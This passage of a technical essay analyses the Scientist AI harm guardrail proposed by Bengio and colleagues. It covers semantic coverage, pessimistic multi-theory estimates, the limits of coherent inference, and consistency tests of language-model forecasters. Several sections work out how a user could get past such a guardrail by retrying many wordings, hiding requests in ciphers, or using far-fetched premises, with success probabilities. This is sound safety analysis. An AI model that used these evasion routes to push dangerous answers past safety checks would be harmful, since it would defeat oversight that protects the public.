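For weakly anchored wordings, Bengio and colleagues rely on a property they call semantic coverage, which means that a Predictor does not confidently exclude the intended reading of a statement unless the data deductively warrant doing so. Doubt about the meaning then becomes uncertainty in the estimate, and a dangerous reading makes the guardrail more likely to withhold.

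Suppose that H is 0.001 if the system abstains or answers an innocent reading of the request, and 0.3 if it answers a dangerous reading. With α at 0.5, the guardrail withholds the answer once the dangerous reading has a weight of about 0.2%. A plainly worded request might give that reading a weight of nearly 100% and a harm estimate of 0.3, while an obscure version gives it 5% and an estimate of 0.016. The guardrail would block both answers, even though the estimates are far apart. This seems to be the best reason to think that the design could give stable verdicts without perfectly stable probabilities. However, the guardrail would also block the answer to an innocent request with a 0.2% chance of a dangerous reading. It would also fail to block a dangerous request if unfamiliar wording led the Predictor to confidently misread it and give the dangerous meaning a weight of, say, 0.1%.

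Bengio and colleagues assume that, with enough contextualised data and computation, the Predictor will have semantic coverage for the kinds of statement that matter. They support this assumption by pointing to the language skills of existing models, anchoring, and the way language builds new sentences from familiar parts. But they concede that skill with language does not guarantee that a factual statement has its intended meaning inside the Predictor. They recommend testing with minimal pairs, which are queries that differ in one controlled respect. The table lists the kinds of test they propose, with invented examples.

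| Test | Example | What should hold |
|---|---|---|
| Fact against reported claim | "Chlorine gas is toxic" and "A leaflet stated that chlorine gas is toxic" | The probabilities may differ |
| Paraphrase or translation | "The patient died" and "Le patient est mort" | The probabilities are equal |
| Contradiction | "The patient is dead" and "The patient is alive" | The sum is at most 1 |
| Entailment | "Ten people were injured" and "Someone was injured" | The first is no more probable than the second |
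| Unfamiliar domain | A factual question on a subject where the training data contain mostly claims | The answer follows the evidence, not the most frequent claim |

The paper contains no results from such tests. It lists stress-testing its semantic assumptions as future work, and LawZero also says they would benefit from it. One experiment would not need a finished system. The full design trains the Predictor from scratch, but the paper suggests that someone could instead fine-tune an existing language model on contextualised data with the new objective and treat the outcome as evidence about the approach. Running the minimal pairs before and after that fine-tuning would show whether the objective reduces sensitivity to wording.

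### One bad wording is enough

Consistency also supports the argument about deception. A Predictor that secretly steered towards harm would have to keep its false answers consistent with its answers to paraphrases, entailments and contradictions of the same questions, because J penalises conflicts between them. Bengio and colleagues imagine a mental-health chatbot that can do the specified harm only if the Predictor wrongly approves 100 replies to each of 100 users. If each error occurred independently in 1% of Predictors, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10 to the power of −20,000.

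The same error rate matters more when a user can try many wordings. If a Predictor's harm estimate is too low for 1% of the possible wordings of a dangerous request, a user who tries 300 independent wordings has about a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. This attack doesn't require the errors to be coordinated, and the paper's theorem doesn't cover adversarial queries or deliberate misuse. The paper's structural reasons for expecting some robustness, such as recording untrusted text as a claim, apply mainly to planted instructions and false statements, which a polite, truthful and oddly worded request doesn't contain.

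### Ambiguous rules and improbable premises

The original 2025 proposal for Scientist AI includes two further rules for difficult cases. One covers ambiguity in the safety specification, the statement of what counts as harm. The guardrail estimates the probability that an action violates at least one plausible interpretation of the specification, and rejects the action if that probability is too high.

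Limiting the probability of violating at least one interpretation can be much stricter than limiting the weighted average. Suppose that three interpretations of "serious harm" have weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and that the probabilities of violating them are 0.001, 0.01 and 0.2. The weighted average is about 0.023, while the probability of violating at least one is between 0.2 and 0.211. With a limit of 0.05, the stricter rule would block an action that averaging would allow. The 2026 version includes doubt about meaning in the posterior, so it averages over interpretations.

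The other rule concerns premises that are almost impossible. A conditional probability is a ratio:

P(y | x) = P(x and y) / P(x).

If P(x) is 0, the ratio P(x and y)/P(x) is undefined, and any answer satisfies the training objective. If P(x) is tiny, small errors become large ones. For example, when P(x) is 0.000001 and P(x and y) is 0.0000001, the ratio is 0.1, but an error of 0.0000001 in P(x and y) changes it to 0 or 0.2. A user could exploit this by wrapping a request in a far-fetched scenario. Under the 2025 proposal, the guardrail would reject queries whose premise falls below a small probability threshold, especially where harm could result.

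Whether a message passes a threshold of this kind depends on how much detail the user includes. If a story has ten independent details, each with a probability of 0.5, its probability is just under 0.001. Leaving out one harmless detail doubles that, so the shorter story might pass where the longer one fails. The exact text of almost any long message is also extremely improbable, so a workable rule would have to use the probability of the situation it describes rather than its wording. The Predictor would then need to recognise the same situation in different wordings, which brings back the problem of synonymy.

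### A deliberately pessimistic estimate

An average over theories can hide a less probable theory that predicts disaster. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) considers using the most alarming plausible theory instead. If one of the theories is right, the highest estimate of harm is at least as high as that theory's. Since the theories are not equally credible, the calculation has to account for each one's posterior probability.

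The simpler of two ways to bound the probability of harm is to multiply each theory's posterior probability by the probability of harm it predicts, pick the theory with the largest product, and report that theory's probability of harm. If the data are independent draws from one fixed source and the true theory is among the candidates, the true theory eventually becomes the most probable. After that, another theory can have the largest product only if its probability of harm is at least as high as the true theory's, so the reported figure is never too low.

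The other method drops the assumption of independent draws. It ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps each one whose probability is at least β times the combined probability of itself and all those ranked above it. It then reports the highest probability of harm that any kept theory gives. If β is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the reported figure is never below the true risk in any context.

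The estimate depends heavily on β. Suppose four theories have posterior probabilities of 0.6, 0.3, 0.08 and 0.02, and give harm probabilities of 0.001, 0.002, 0.2 and 0.9. The ordinary average is about 0.035. With β at 0.05, the method keeps the first three theories and reports 0.2. With β at 0.1, it keeps only the first two and reports 0.002, far below the average. Although the method is meant to be cautious, it can give a lower estimate than the average if the cutoff removes the theories that predict harm.

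Bengio and colleagues tried both methods on a simulated gambling machine with ten options. Each option had a visible list of ten zeros and ones, and a hidden list of the same length determined which positions paid. The machine exploded if a payoff exceeded a set level, so the most lucrative options were also the most dangerous. A round lasted at most 25 choices. Each of the 1,024 possible hidden lists counted as one theory. They ran 10,000 rounds with each guardrail, including one that used the ordinary posterior average and one that was given the true hidden list.

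With β close to 0, the second method rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With β close to 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it performed much like the ordinary average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The simpler method was about as conservative as the second method with a low β. For actions with a true harm probability of 0.5, a high β usually led to underestimates. With equal prior weight on all 1,024 theories, the theoretical guarantee requires a β below about 0.00005 for 95% confidence.

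The game shows that a pessimistic guardrail can work when a computer can list every theory, but at moderate settings the guardrail has no clear advantage over averaging. The game involves no language, so it cannot show how such a guardrail would respond to paraphrased queries.

### Which rules a pessimistic estimate obeys

The highest probability that any theory in a fixed set assigns to an event follows some of the rules of probability. It lies between 0 and 1, and it equals 1 for an event that must happen. It is also consistent with entailment. If every theory makes ten or more injuries no more probable than at least one injury, the highest figure for ten or more cannot exceed the highest figure for at least one. Two wordings get the same figure if every theory in the set treats them as equivalent. A single theory that treats them differently can make the figures differ, and giving that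 theory less weight does not reduce its effect as it would in an average.

When theories disagree, their highest estimates are not additive. If one theory puts H at 0.02 and another puts it at 0.2, the highest figure for H is 0.2 and the highest for "not H" is 0.98, which sum to 1.18. Someone who only sold tickets at these prices would be safe from a guaranteed loss, but someone who also had to buy at them would lose 0.18 on the pair. The highest figures for the parts of a question also need not agree with the highest figure for the whole. Suppose the two theories give the following figures for the cleaning-products question.

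| | P(M) | P(H given M) | P(H given not M) | P(H) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First theory | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.00995 |
| Second theory | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0145 |
| Highest value | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.0145 |

The direct worst case is 0.0145. Taking the worst case for each part gives 0.05 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.01, or 0.0349, where 0.99 is the highest probability of "not M". With a fixed set of theories, the figure built from the parts cannot be lower than the direct one, so a residual in that direction results from the method and does not indicate a faulty network. A tester should therefore check such an estimator against the ordering rule, not the sums.

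The simpler method can break even the ordering rule, because it may choose a different theory for each event. Suppose the first theory has weight 0.6 and gives H a probability of 0.3 and H10, ten or more injuries, a probability of 0.01. The second has weight 0.4 and gives them probabilities of 0.4 and 0.35. For H, the products of weight and probability are 0.18 and 0.16, so the method uses the first theory and reports 0.3. For H10, they are 0.006 and 0.14, so it uses the second and reports 0.35. The narrower event, H10, gets a higher probability than H, although each theory is coherent by itself.

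If the later guardrail rule compares worst-case estimates, it can miss an increase in risk. Suppose that releasing an answer raises H from 0.001 to 0.01 under the first theory, while H is 0.2 either way under the second. The highest estimate is 0.2 for both release and abstention, so the difference is 0 and the guardrail releases the answer, despite the tenfold increase in risk under the first theory. A designer would have to calculate the increase under each theory and then take the largest.

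All of these results assume that the system has the right set of theories. In practice, a neural network would have to search for an alarming but plausible theory each time, and if it found different theories for different wordings, the ordering rule could fail again. The 2024 paper by Bengio and colleagues describes approximating the plausible set as much more difficult than approximating the posterior alone. It also leaves open how to correct for errors in the learned estimates and how to ensure that an AI agent proposing actions has not learned to find loopholes in them.

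## Why a predictor with limited computation will be partly incoherent

LawZero intends its Predictor to approximate a posterior that nobody can compute exactly. The approximation will contain errors, which may differ between two descriptions of the same event. How much this matters depends partly on who chooses the wording, because a user looking for errors can find ones that ordinary users would rarely encounter.

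### The cost of exact answers

A Bayesian network links variables together and gives each one a table of probabilities that depend only on the variables that link directly to it. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in such networks is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would also solve a large family of other problems quickly, including many logic puzzles. Nobody has found a fast method for those problems, and most computer scientists think none exists. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximate inference is also NP-hard, even if the estimated probability may be off by almost 0.5.

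A small example shows why such a generous margin of error does not help. Take a logic puzzle with n yes-or-no variables and set each variable by a coin toss. Add an alarm and a switch, which is also set by a coin toss. If the switch is on, the alarm sounds when the n tosses solve the puzzle. If the switch is off, the alarm sounds only when all n tosses and ten extra tosses come up heads. Suppose the alarm sounds. If the puzzle has no solution, the switch must be off, so the probability that it is on is 0. If the puzzle has at least one solution, "on" is at least 1,024 times as probable as "off", so the probability that the switch is on is above 0.999. Anyone who could estimate this probability to within 0.49 could therefore tell whether the puzzle has a solution.

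Checking a set of probabilities for coherence is also hard. This task, called probabilistic satisfiability, asks whether any single distribution over possible worlds fits a given list of statements and probabilities. *Quantitative Logic Reasoning* (2019) explains that, by de Finetti's theorem, this is the same as deciding whether the list is free of Dutch books. With 300 basic statements, there are about 2 × 10^90 possible worlds. Georgakopoulos and colleagues proved in the 1980s that the problem is NP-complete, according to *The Complexity of Satisfiability in Non-Iterated and Iterated Probabilistic Logics* (2017). This means that it is NP-hard and that a computer can check a proposed solution quickly. *Coherence of probabilistic constraints on Nash equilibria* (2022) gives a short argument for the hardness. If every probability on the list is 1, the question becomes whether all the statements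 can be true together, which is the standard NP-complete problem.

The problem stays NP-hard even when each statement joins at most two basic ones, as in "A or not B", according to *On the Complexity of the Numerically Definite Syllogistic and Related Fragments*. Without probabilities, a computer can solve that case quickly. Conditional probabilities, which a guardrail uses constantly, probably make the problem harder. *Probabilistic and Causal Satisfiability* (2025) cites a proof by Mossé and colleagues that the version with conditional probabilities is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers.

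These are worst-case results. A computer can easily check a dozen related harm estimates, and many practical questions have enough structure to make inference manageable. The results also do not show that a fast predictor must be incoherent. A designer could draw 1,000 possible worlds once, store them, and answer every question with the share of those worlds in which the statement is true. The answers would always be consistent across negations, conjunctions and entailments. But a harm with a true probability of 0.0001 would have about a 90% chance of appearing in none of the stored worlds, and the predictor would then give it a probability of 0 however the question was worded. The predictor also could not answer questions about a context that matched none of the stored worlds.

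It is hard for a predictor with limited computation to be both coherent and accurate, especially about rare events and unusual contexts. Bengio and colleagues accept that exact inference is typically intractable. They write that claims about approaching the posterior hold only up to an error that depends on the computing budget, and they leave measuring that error to future work.

### Equivalences that take work to recognise

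Some of a predictor's uncertainty is about facts that already follow from the information it has. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes two ways to be unsure what a known computer program will output. A person may not know the program's input, perhaps because a hidden coin toss decided it, or may not have had time to work out what the program does. Thinking longer can reduce only the second kind of uncertainty.

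Probability theory does not allow uncertainty of the second kind. If the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7, that fact follows from the axioms of arithmetic. It is therefore true whenever 1 + 1 = 2 is true, so the ordering rule for entailing queries makes it at least as probable. A perfect Bayesian must be certain of the digit without calculating it, a requirement philosophers call logical omniscience. *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) points out that a distribution coherent with arithmetic must give probability 1 to the correct output of every computation that eventually stops.

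The requirement matters for harm estimates because a user can hide a request behind a calculation. They might identify a chemical by a riddle, write the question in a home-made cipher and ask for the reply in the same cipher. A reasoner with unlimited time would decode the request and treat it like the same request in plain language, apart from what the use of a cipher suggests about the user. A predictor that stops before it has decoded the request has to guess. Bengio and colleagues do not assume that their Predictor recognises everything that follows from its data, because working this out can take a lot of computation.

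Logical induction is a theory of how a reasoner with limited time should assign probabilities to logical sentences. The probability of each sentence is the price of a share that pays 1 if the sentence is true. Each day the reasoner posts new prices, while a separate process slowly proves theorems. De Finetti's criterion forbids prices that allow any combination of bets to guarantee a profit. Garrabrant and colleagues require only that no trader whose strategy a computer can work out quickly can make unlimited profits over time while risking a limited amount. They proved that a computable algorithm can meet this weaker criterion.

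One of their example traders compares the price of a sentence with the price of its double negation. If the prices differ by δ, the trader buys δ shares of the cheaper sentence and sells δ shares of the more expensive one, for a guaranteed profit of δ². If a gap of 0.1 lasted forever, the trader would make 0.01 every day and its total profit would grow without limit. The criterion therefore requires the gap to close eventually, but it sets no deadline. A reasoner could keep the gap open for a million days, lose 10,000 to this trader and still satisfy the criterion.

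The resulting probabilities are fully coherent only in the limit of unlimited time. A reasoner could meet that guarantee and still give 100% to each of two incompatible outputs of a program until it had finished running the program. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove the stronger result that, if a program can quickly list a series of related sentences, such as pairs that exclude each other, the probabilities will come to fit the relationship, often long before anyone proves the individual sentences. A logical inductor would therefore come to give similar probabilities to a systematic family of paraphrases, but nobody can say in general how long this would take. A computable rule that gave, for every provable sentence, a time after which its probability stays close to 1 would let a computer decide which sentences are provable, and no computer can do that for a theory as rich as arithmetic.

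Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It shows that a reasoner with limited time can become more coherent in a principled way. But a guardrail has to judge each request as it arrives, and theorems about behaviour in the limit don't bound its error on any particular request.

### One network and many separate errors

The Scientist AI design relies on amortised inference: one network is trained to answer all queries in a single pass, instead of computing each posterior from scratch. An exact calculation would find the probability of an event by adding up the probabilities of the worlds in which it happens. If two sentences were true in exactly the same worlds, their sums would be identical. A network instead converts each sentence into numbers and passes them through its weights. Both sentences use the same weights, so training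 on one often improves the answer to the other, but nothing in the calculation forces the answers to be equal.

Researchers call the accuracy lost by sharing one network among all queries the amortisation gap. It is likely to be uneven, because common queries have the most influence on training. Suppose that the network's errors in log-odds are typically 0.1, but that its error is 2 on a slang term that appears in one training query in a million. Eliminating that error would lower the average squared error by 0.000004. Reducing all the other errors from 0.1 to 0.09998 would lower it by about as much. Training that minimises only the average error therefore does not favour the first improvement, although it might matter far more for a guardrail.

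Even a predictor with a guaranteed accuracy can contradict itself. Suppose every estimate is within d of the ideal posterior. If two wordings have the same posterior p, both estimates lie between p − d and p + d, so they can differ by as much as 2d. An event can also receive an estimate up to 2d higher than an event it entails. If someone divides a risk into k non-overlapping parts, the sum of the estimates for the parts can differ from the direct estimate by as much as (k + 1)d.

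Suppose a simplified guardrail releases an answer only if the harm estimate is below 1%, and d is 0.5 percentage points. An answer with a true risk (the ideal posterior's figure) of 1.2% could then receive an estimate of 0.8% in one wording, and be released, but 1.7% in another, and be withheld. The guardrail will always withhold answers with a true risk above 1.5% and always release those below 0.5%. Between these figures, the verdict can depend on the wording.

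Bengio and colleagues suggest a safety margin for this problem. To keep the true risk below 1% when d is 0.5 percentage points, the guardrail should release answers only when the estimate is below 0.5%. An error of one percentage point would be excellent in most kinds of forecasting, but if d is that large, the margin uses up the entire limit and the guardrail can release nothing.

A bound in log-odds is more useful for rare harms because the error it allows in the probability shrinks as the probability does. If no estimate is wrong by more than 0.5 in log-odds, the guardrail can keep the true risk below 1% by limiting the estimate to about 0.6%. The full design compares release with abstention, so the errors in the two estimates can add up. If each estimate can be wrong by up to 0.1, their difference can be wrong by up to 0.2, and the differences for two wordings of a request can be up to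 0.4 apart.

### Typical queries and chosen ones

Bengio and colleagues argue for accuracy using a property called epistemic caution, which concerns confident mistakes. They do not claim an error bound that holds for every query. For a small number ρ, the Predictor fails on a query if it returns less than ρ/2 when the posterior is above ρ, or more than 1 − ρ/2 when the posterior is below 1 − ρ. With ρ at 0.02, the first kind of failure is an estimate below 1% for an event whose posterior probability is above 2%. A guardrail with a 1% limit most needs to avoid these mistakes. Training produces epistemic caution if, for every ρ, the share of queries on which the Predictor fails falls to zero as training continues.

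The proof that Scientist AI would have this property is short. Bengio and colleagues assume that the Predictor converges to the posterior, meaning that the share of deployment queries with an error above a shrinking tolerance goes to zero. A failure requires an error larger than ρ/2, so the share of failures must also go to zero. The proof depends almost entirely on the convergence assumption, which nobody has tested.

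Both the assumption and the result are about fractions of the queries that the system receives in use. Suppose the Predictor fails on one query in 100,000. A million ordinary queries a day would then produce about ten failures, few of them for people trying to do harm. An attacker, however, tries many wordings of a single dangerous request, discards the refusals and keeps whatever the guardrail releases. Every dangerous answer they collect comes from a failure, however rare failures are in ordinary traffic. Their choice of wording also depends on the Predictor's mistakes, so retraining the Predictor changes the queries they send.

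Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that after any finite amount of training, the Predictor may be overconfident on some rare queries. They compare these queries to experiments that overturn an established theory by testing untried conditions. In principle, enough training would remove every failure, because the design limits the length of queries and the training objective reaches zero only when the Predictor answers every permitted query correctly. But a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments allows 10^100 different texts of 20 fragments. Training could cover only a tiny fraction of them, so the network's accuracy on the rest depends on how well it generalises.

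### Ten thousand errors or one

How dangerous a given error rate is depends heavily on how many errors a harmful outcome requires. If the outcome requires m independent errors, each with probability p, and there is only one chance at each, its probability is

p^m.

If a single error is enough and a user can try k independent wordings, the probability of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p at 1% and m at 10,000, the first formula gives 10^−20,000, as in the mental-health example. With p still at 1% and k at 100, the second gives 63%. In the mental-health example, p is the share of Predictors that make a particular error, while in the search it is the share of wordings on which one fixed Predictor errs.

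The safety theorem of Bengio and colleagues concerns only the first case. This seems reasonable for some of the harms they have in mind, such as a gradual concentration of power, because one wrong estimate would do little harm. But if a user asks for dangerous instructions, one released answer may be all they want.

Better accuracy also helps much less against an attacker who searches over wordings. Cutting p from 1% to 0.1% lowers the first figure from 10^−20,000 to 10^−30,000. But an attacker who needs a 50% chance of at least one success only has to try 693 wordings instead of 69, which is a small obstacle if a program writes them.

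Requiring several errors is not always a strong defence either. Suppose a plan needs 100 released answers, and the user sees each verdict and can try again. They then need an average of 100 wordings per answer, or 10,000 in total. The first formula would give odds of 10^−200, but only because it covers one attempt at each step. An operator can make retrying harder by limiting attempts, or by including the request history in the Predictor's context so that a long run of reworded requests counts as evidence of malice.

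### Searching through noisy estimates

The 1% error rate above was an assumption. A slightly more realistic calculation starts with the size of the rewording noise, which is how much a model's answers vary when the same question is reworded. Suppose that an answer has a true risk of 5% and that the guardrail withholds answers whose estimated risk is 1% or more. Each wording adds an independent error to the log-odds, drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The log-odds of 5% are −2.94 and those of 1% are −4.60, so the guardrail releases the answer only if the error is below −1.65. An error that far below the mean (3.3 standard deviations) occurs for about 0.05% of wordings. A user who tries 1,000 wordings therefore has a 38% chance of getting the answer at least once.

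| Standard deviation of the noise (log-odds) | Release of one wording | At least one release in 100 | At least one release in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.000002% | 0.0002% | 0.002% |
| 0.5 | 0.05% | 5% | 38% |
| 0.7 | 0.9% | 60% | 99.99% |
| 1.0 | 4.9% | 99% | Almost certain |

The result depends heavily on the amount of noise. At 0.3, this search almost never gets past the guardrail, while at 0.7 a persistent user almost always will. Nobody has measured the noise level for a Scientist AI Predictor. The model may also overstate the danger, because similar wordings tend to produce similar errors, so 1,000 paraphrases may amount to far fewer independent attempts. But attackers who can see the estimates, or guess them from the replies, can do better than choosing wordings at random, because they can keep changing a wording in whatever direction lowers the estimate.

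A guardrail could write several versions of each request, obtain a risk estimate for each and average the log-odds. Averaging four estimates reduces the standard deviation from 0.5 to 0.25, and the chance of releasing the answer with a 5% risk on one attempt falls to about two in 100 billion. Averaging also reduces needless refusals. An answer with a true risk of 0.5% should pass, but a guardrail that uses a single estimate blocks it 8% of the time, compared with 0.3% for one that averages four.

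Alternatively, the guardrail could use the highest of the four estimates. It would then release the dangerous answer only if all four were below the limit, which has a probability of about 5 in 100 trillion. But it would also block the harmless 0.5% answer 29% of the time, because at least one of the four estimates would reach the limit. Averaging seems the better choice if the noise is independent.

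Averaging fails when the rewordings share an error. Let s be the standard deviation of the error that all versions of a request have in common, and r that of the part that varies independently between them. The average of m versions then has a standard deviation of

√(s² + r²/m).

Averaging over more versions reduces only the second term. If s is 0.4 and r is 0.3, a single estimate has a standard deviation of 0.5, and averaging cannot reduce it below 0.4.

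Averaging sometimes makes the guardrail worse. Suppose the network underestimates the risk of a whole topic by 1.8 in log-odds in every wording, with independent noise of 0.5 in each estimate. Its estimates for the 5% answer then centre on about 0.9%. A single estimate releases the answer 62% of the time, while the average of 16 releases it 88% of the time, because averaging removes the noise that sometimes raises an estimate enough to block the answer. Taking the highest of the 16 would still block the answer almost every time, but only because the estimates are noisy. If every estimate were 0.9%, neither method would help.

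Shared errors seem likely in practice. If a network misreads a euphemism, its own paraphrases will probably preserve the misreading. Using a different network may not solve this. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, separate monitors tended to pass the same softly worded requests that the target model answered.

### When sampling inflates small risks

Random noise averages out over enough questions, but some approximations push related estimates in the same direction. *The Bayesian Sampler* (Zhu, Sanborn and Chater, 2020) proposes that this is why people's probability judgments are incoherent. In this account, the brain estimates probabilities by drawing samples, for example by imagining or remembering cases, rather than storing them. Small samples often give extreme answers. If an event has a probability of 5%, ten samples will contain no cases of it about 60%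 of the time, which suggests that it is impossible. In this account, people therefore combine the samples with a generic prior, which pulls their estimates away from 0 and 1.

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, write out the mathematics. If the underlying probability is θ, the predictor draws N samples and the prior is a symmetric Beta distribution with parameter β, then the average estimate is

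(Nθ + β) / (N + 2β).

With β at 1, this is the same as adding one imaginary case in which the event happened and one in which it did not. The table shows the average estimates from 100 samples.

| True probability | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.98% |
| 0.1% | 1.08% |
| 0.25% | 1.23% |
| 1% | 1.96% |
| 5% | 5.88% |
| 50% | 50% |

The predictor inflates the smallest probabilities the most in relative terms. Suppose that a 1% risk consists of four separate risks of 0.25% each. The predictor's average estimate for the whole is 1.96%, but its estimates for the parts average 1.23% each and add up to 4.90%. The underlying probabilities are coherent, but the estimates for the parts add up to more than the estimate for the whole because the predictor adds the imaginary case once for the whole and once for each of the four parts.

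A consistent prior would avoid this by giving each part a quarter of an imaginary case. But a predictor that keeps no memory between queries receives a question about one part without any information about how many other parts the questioner has in mind. It would need a single prior that covers all possible divisions, as the ideal posterior does.

The prior makes individual estimates more accurate for some events and less accurate for others. With ten samples and β at 1, it lowers the average squared error for a 50% event from 0.025 to 0.017, but raises it for a 5% event from 0.005 to 0.009. A symmetric prior is therefore a poor choice for rare harms. A prior weighted towards small probabilities would inflate their estimates less, but if the predictor applied any fixed prior separately to each question, the estimates for the parts would still add up to somewhat more than the estimate for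 the whole.

Inflated estimates mostly lead to more refusals when a guardrail uses a fixed limit, but they can hide a real increase in the probability of harm when it compares release with abstention. Suppose that releasing an answer raises the probability of harm from 0.1% to 1%, an increase of 2.3 in log-odds. The average estimates in the table rise only from 1.08% to 1.96%, an increase of 0.6. A guardrail with α at 1 should withhold this answer, but it would release it based on those estimates.

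Scientist AI's Explainer averages over sampled statements, but the design does not add a generic prior to the result, so it would not necessarily work like a Bayesian sampler. A trained network could still behave similarly if it falls back on moderate probabilities for unfamiliar questions. Bengio and colleagues suggest starting training with estimates near 50%, partly because this makes false assurances of safety less likely at the start, and estimates might stay closer to 50% on queries that training rarely covers.

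The pattern also does not prove that sampling is the cause. Zhu and Griffiths discuss a rival theory by Costello and Watts, in which people add no prior but random noise corrupts some of their samples. If each sample has the same small chance of being misread, the average estimates follow the same straight line as in the Bayesian sampler. In both theories, averaging over paraphrases would remove the scatter but leave persistent incoherence, because the estimates for the parts would still add up to too much.

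## Tests of language models on negations, conjunctions and entailments

Experimenters can measure the coherence of existing language models by asking logically linked questions separately and comparing the answers. They don't need to know or wait for the outcomes. The results do not give the Predictor's error rates, but they show which coherence rules networks of this general kind tend to break, and how much the measurements depend on how the questions are asked.

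### Asking linked questions separately

Costello and Watts developed the method to study people, and Zhu and Griffiths applied it to GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo and two sizes of LLaMA-2. They used 24 pairs of events, half about the weather in England on a random day in 2025 and half about politics and society. For each pair A and B they asked for the probabilities of A, of B, of "A and B", of "A or B" and of combinations with "not", each in its own prompt. They then combined the answers into sums that must equal zero, such as

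P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B)

P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B).

The models' answers broke these rules systematically. Sums with equal numbers of plus and minus terms came out close to zero on average, while sums with more plus terms came out positive. This would happen if every answer were too high by a similar amount. If each were 0.05 too high, a sum with equal numbers of plus and minus terms would still be 0, but a sum with one extra plus term would be 0.05, so a test that used only the first kind would miss the error. The Bayesian sampler produces the same pattern. Larger models had smaller errors, but none of the four was coherent.

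Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, built an automatic version with ten rules. They collected questions about future events from prediction markets and news articles. GPT-4o wrote the linked questions, and another model call checked that the links held. The table gives results on seven of the rules for OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time.

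| Rule | What it requires | Failures, market questions | Failures, news questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 58% | 52% |
| Paraphrase | Equal answers | 56% | 53% |
| Entailment | If A entails B, P(A) is no higher than P(B) | 27% | 18% |
| Conjunction | P(A and B) lies within its bounds | 24% | 23% |
| Disjunction | P(A or B) lies within its bounds | 48% | 48% |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 41% | 66% |
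| Total probability | P(A) equals the weighted average over B and not B | 47% | 45% |

More than half of the paraphrase pairs failed. Some may have failed because the paraphrase changed the question's meaning, since GPT-4o also had to rewrite the detailed criteria for deciding the outcome, and a model rather than a person checked the result. Others may have failed because forecasts vary a little from run to run. Still, a pair failed only if the gap between its forecasts was fairly large, equivalent to giving 50% to an event and 60% to its negation.

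Consistency under paraphrase was only a weak sign of accuracy. Across the forecasters tested, paraphrase scores correlated with accuracy at 0.57 on the market questions but only 0.13 on the news questions, and negation scores at 0.60 and −0.36. Scores on the conditional rule correlated much more strongly, at 0.92 and 0.71. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes the paraphrase and negation checks but fails the conditional one, because 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5.

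Paleka and colleagues also tried to repair the forecasts by asking a linked question each time and reconciling the two answers. This made the forecaster more consistent on the rule used for the repair, but did not reliably improve its consistency on other rules or its accuracy. The repair is incomplete even for paraphrases. If a model gives 50% to a question, 60% to a paraphrase of it and 70% to a paraphrase of the paraphrase, reconciling each question with the next gives about 55% for the first and 65% for the second, which are still 10 points apart.

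*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) describes inconsistency across related questions as a remaining weakness of more recent forecasters, which search for information and reason over several steps. It notes that detecting a conflict is much easier than removing it without losing accuracy. Its method compares the reasoning behind the conflicting forecasts as well as the numbers.

### A score that overlooks small probabilities

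Paleka and colleagues measure a failure by the profit a trader could guarantee. At fixed prices a trader could repeat a Dutch book for ever, so they treat the forecaster as a market maker whose price moves with each trade. A trader who moves the price of an event from p₀ to p₁ gains log(p₁/p₀) if the event happens and log((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)) if it does not, using natural logarithms. When two paraphrases have prices p and q, the trader's best plan is to move both to the average of the two in log-odds. The profit is then the same whatever happens:

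−2 log( √(pq) + √((1 − p)(1 − q)) ).

For example, if the prices are 70% and 40%, the trader moves both to 55.5% and makes a profit of 0.095. A pair fails the check if its score is 0.01 or more.

| Two answers to the same question | Score | Result | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 35% | 0.023 | Fail | 0.62 |
| 5% and 0.5% | 0.024 | Fail | 2.35 |
| 1% and 0.1% | 0.005 | Pass | 2.31 |
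| 0.9% and 0.01% | 0.007 | Pass | 4.51 |

The first two rows have almost the same score but very different consequences. A guardrail with a 1% limit would withhold the answer at both 50% and 35%, but it would withhold the answer at 5% and release it at 0.5%. An average over many pairs would count these two disagreements almost equally.

For small probabilities the score is roughly (√p − √q)², so dividing both estimates by ten divides the score by ten, although the gap in log-odds barely changes. Two estimates below 0.99% always pass, even if one of them is 0. This is reasonable for ranking general forecasters, because little money changes hands over rare events. It would be a bad way to certify a harm estimator, because most of its decisions fall in this low range, where it could pass every paraphrase check and still give estimates that reverse the decision when the wording changes. A tester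 would need to report gaps in log-odds, or count how often the estimates for the two wordings fall on opposite sides of the limit.

### Guaranteed losses on stock forecasts

Each rule in those tests covers a few questions at a time. In *Dutch Books for Language Models* (September 2026), Isaiah Andrews of MIT and Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago checked whole sets of answers together. They showed a model a stock's last 60 daily returns, with the company's name removed, and asked about the next day's return. They divided the possible returns into four ranges, with cut points at zero and at one standard deviation above and below zero. Those ranges can be combined into 14 events that are neither certain nor impossible. The model answered each question in a separate session, without access to its other answers, as it would if different users asked.

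A linear program then searched for the combination of bets that guaranteed the largest profit per unit staked. This profit equals the smallest d such that moving each answer by at most d could make the whole set coherent. In the earlier example of two adjoining ranges, the guaranteed profit was 0.011, and raising the answer for each part by 0.011 and lowering the answer for the whole by the same amount removes the conflict.

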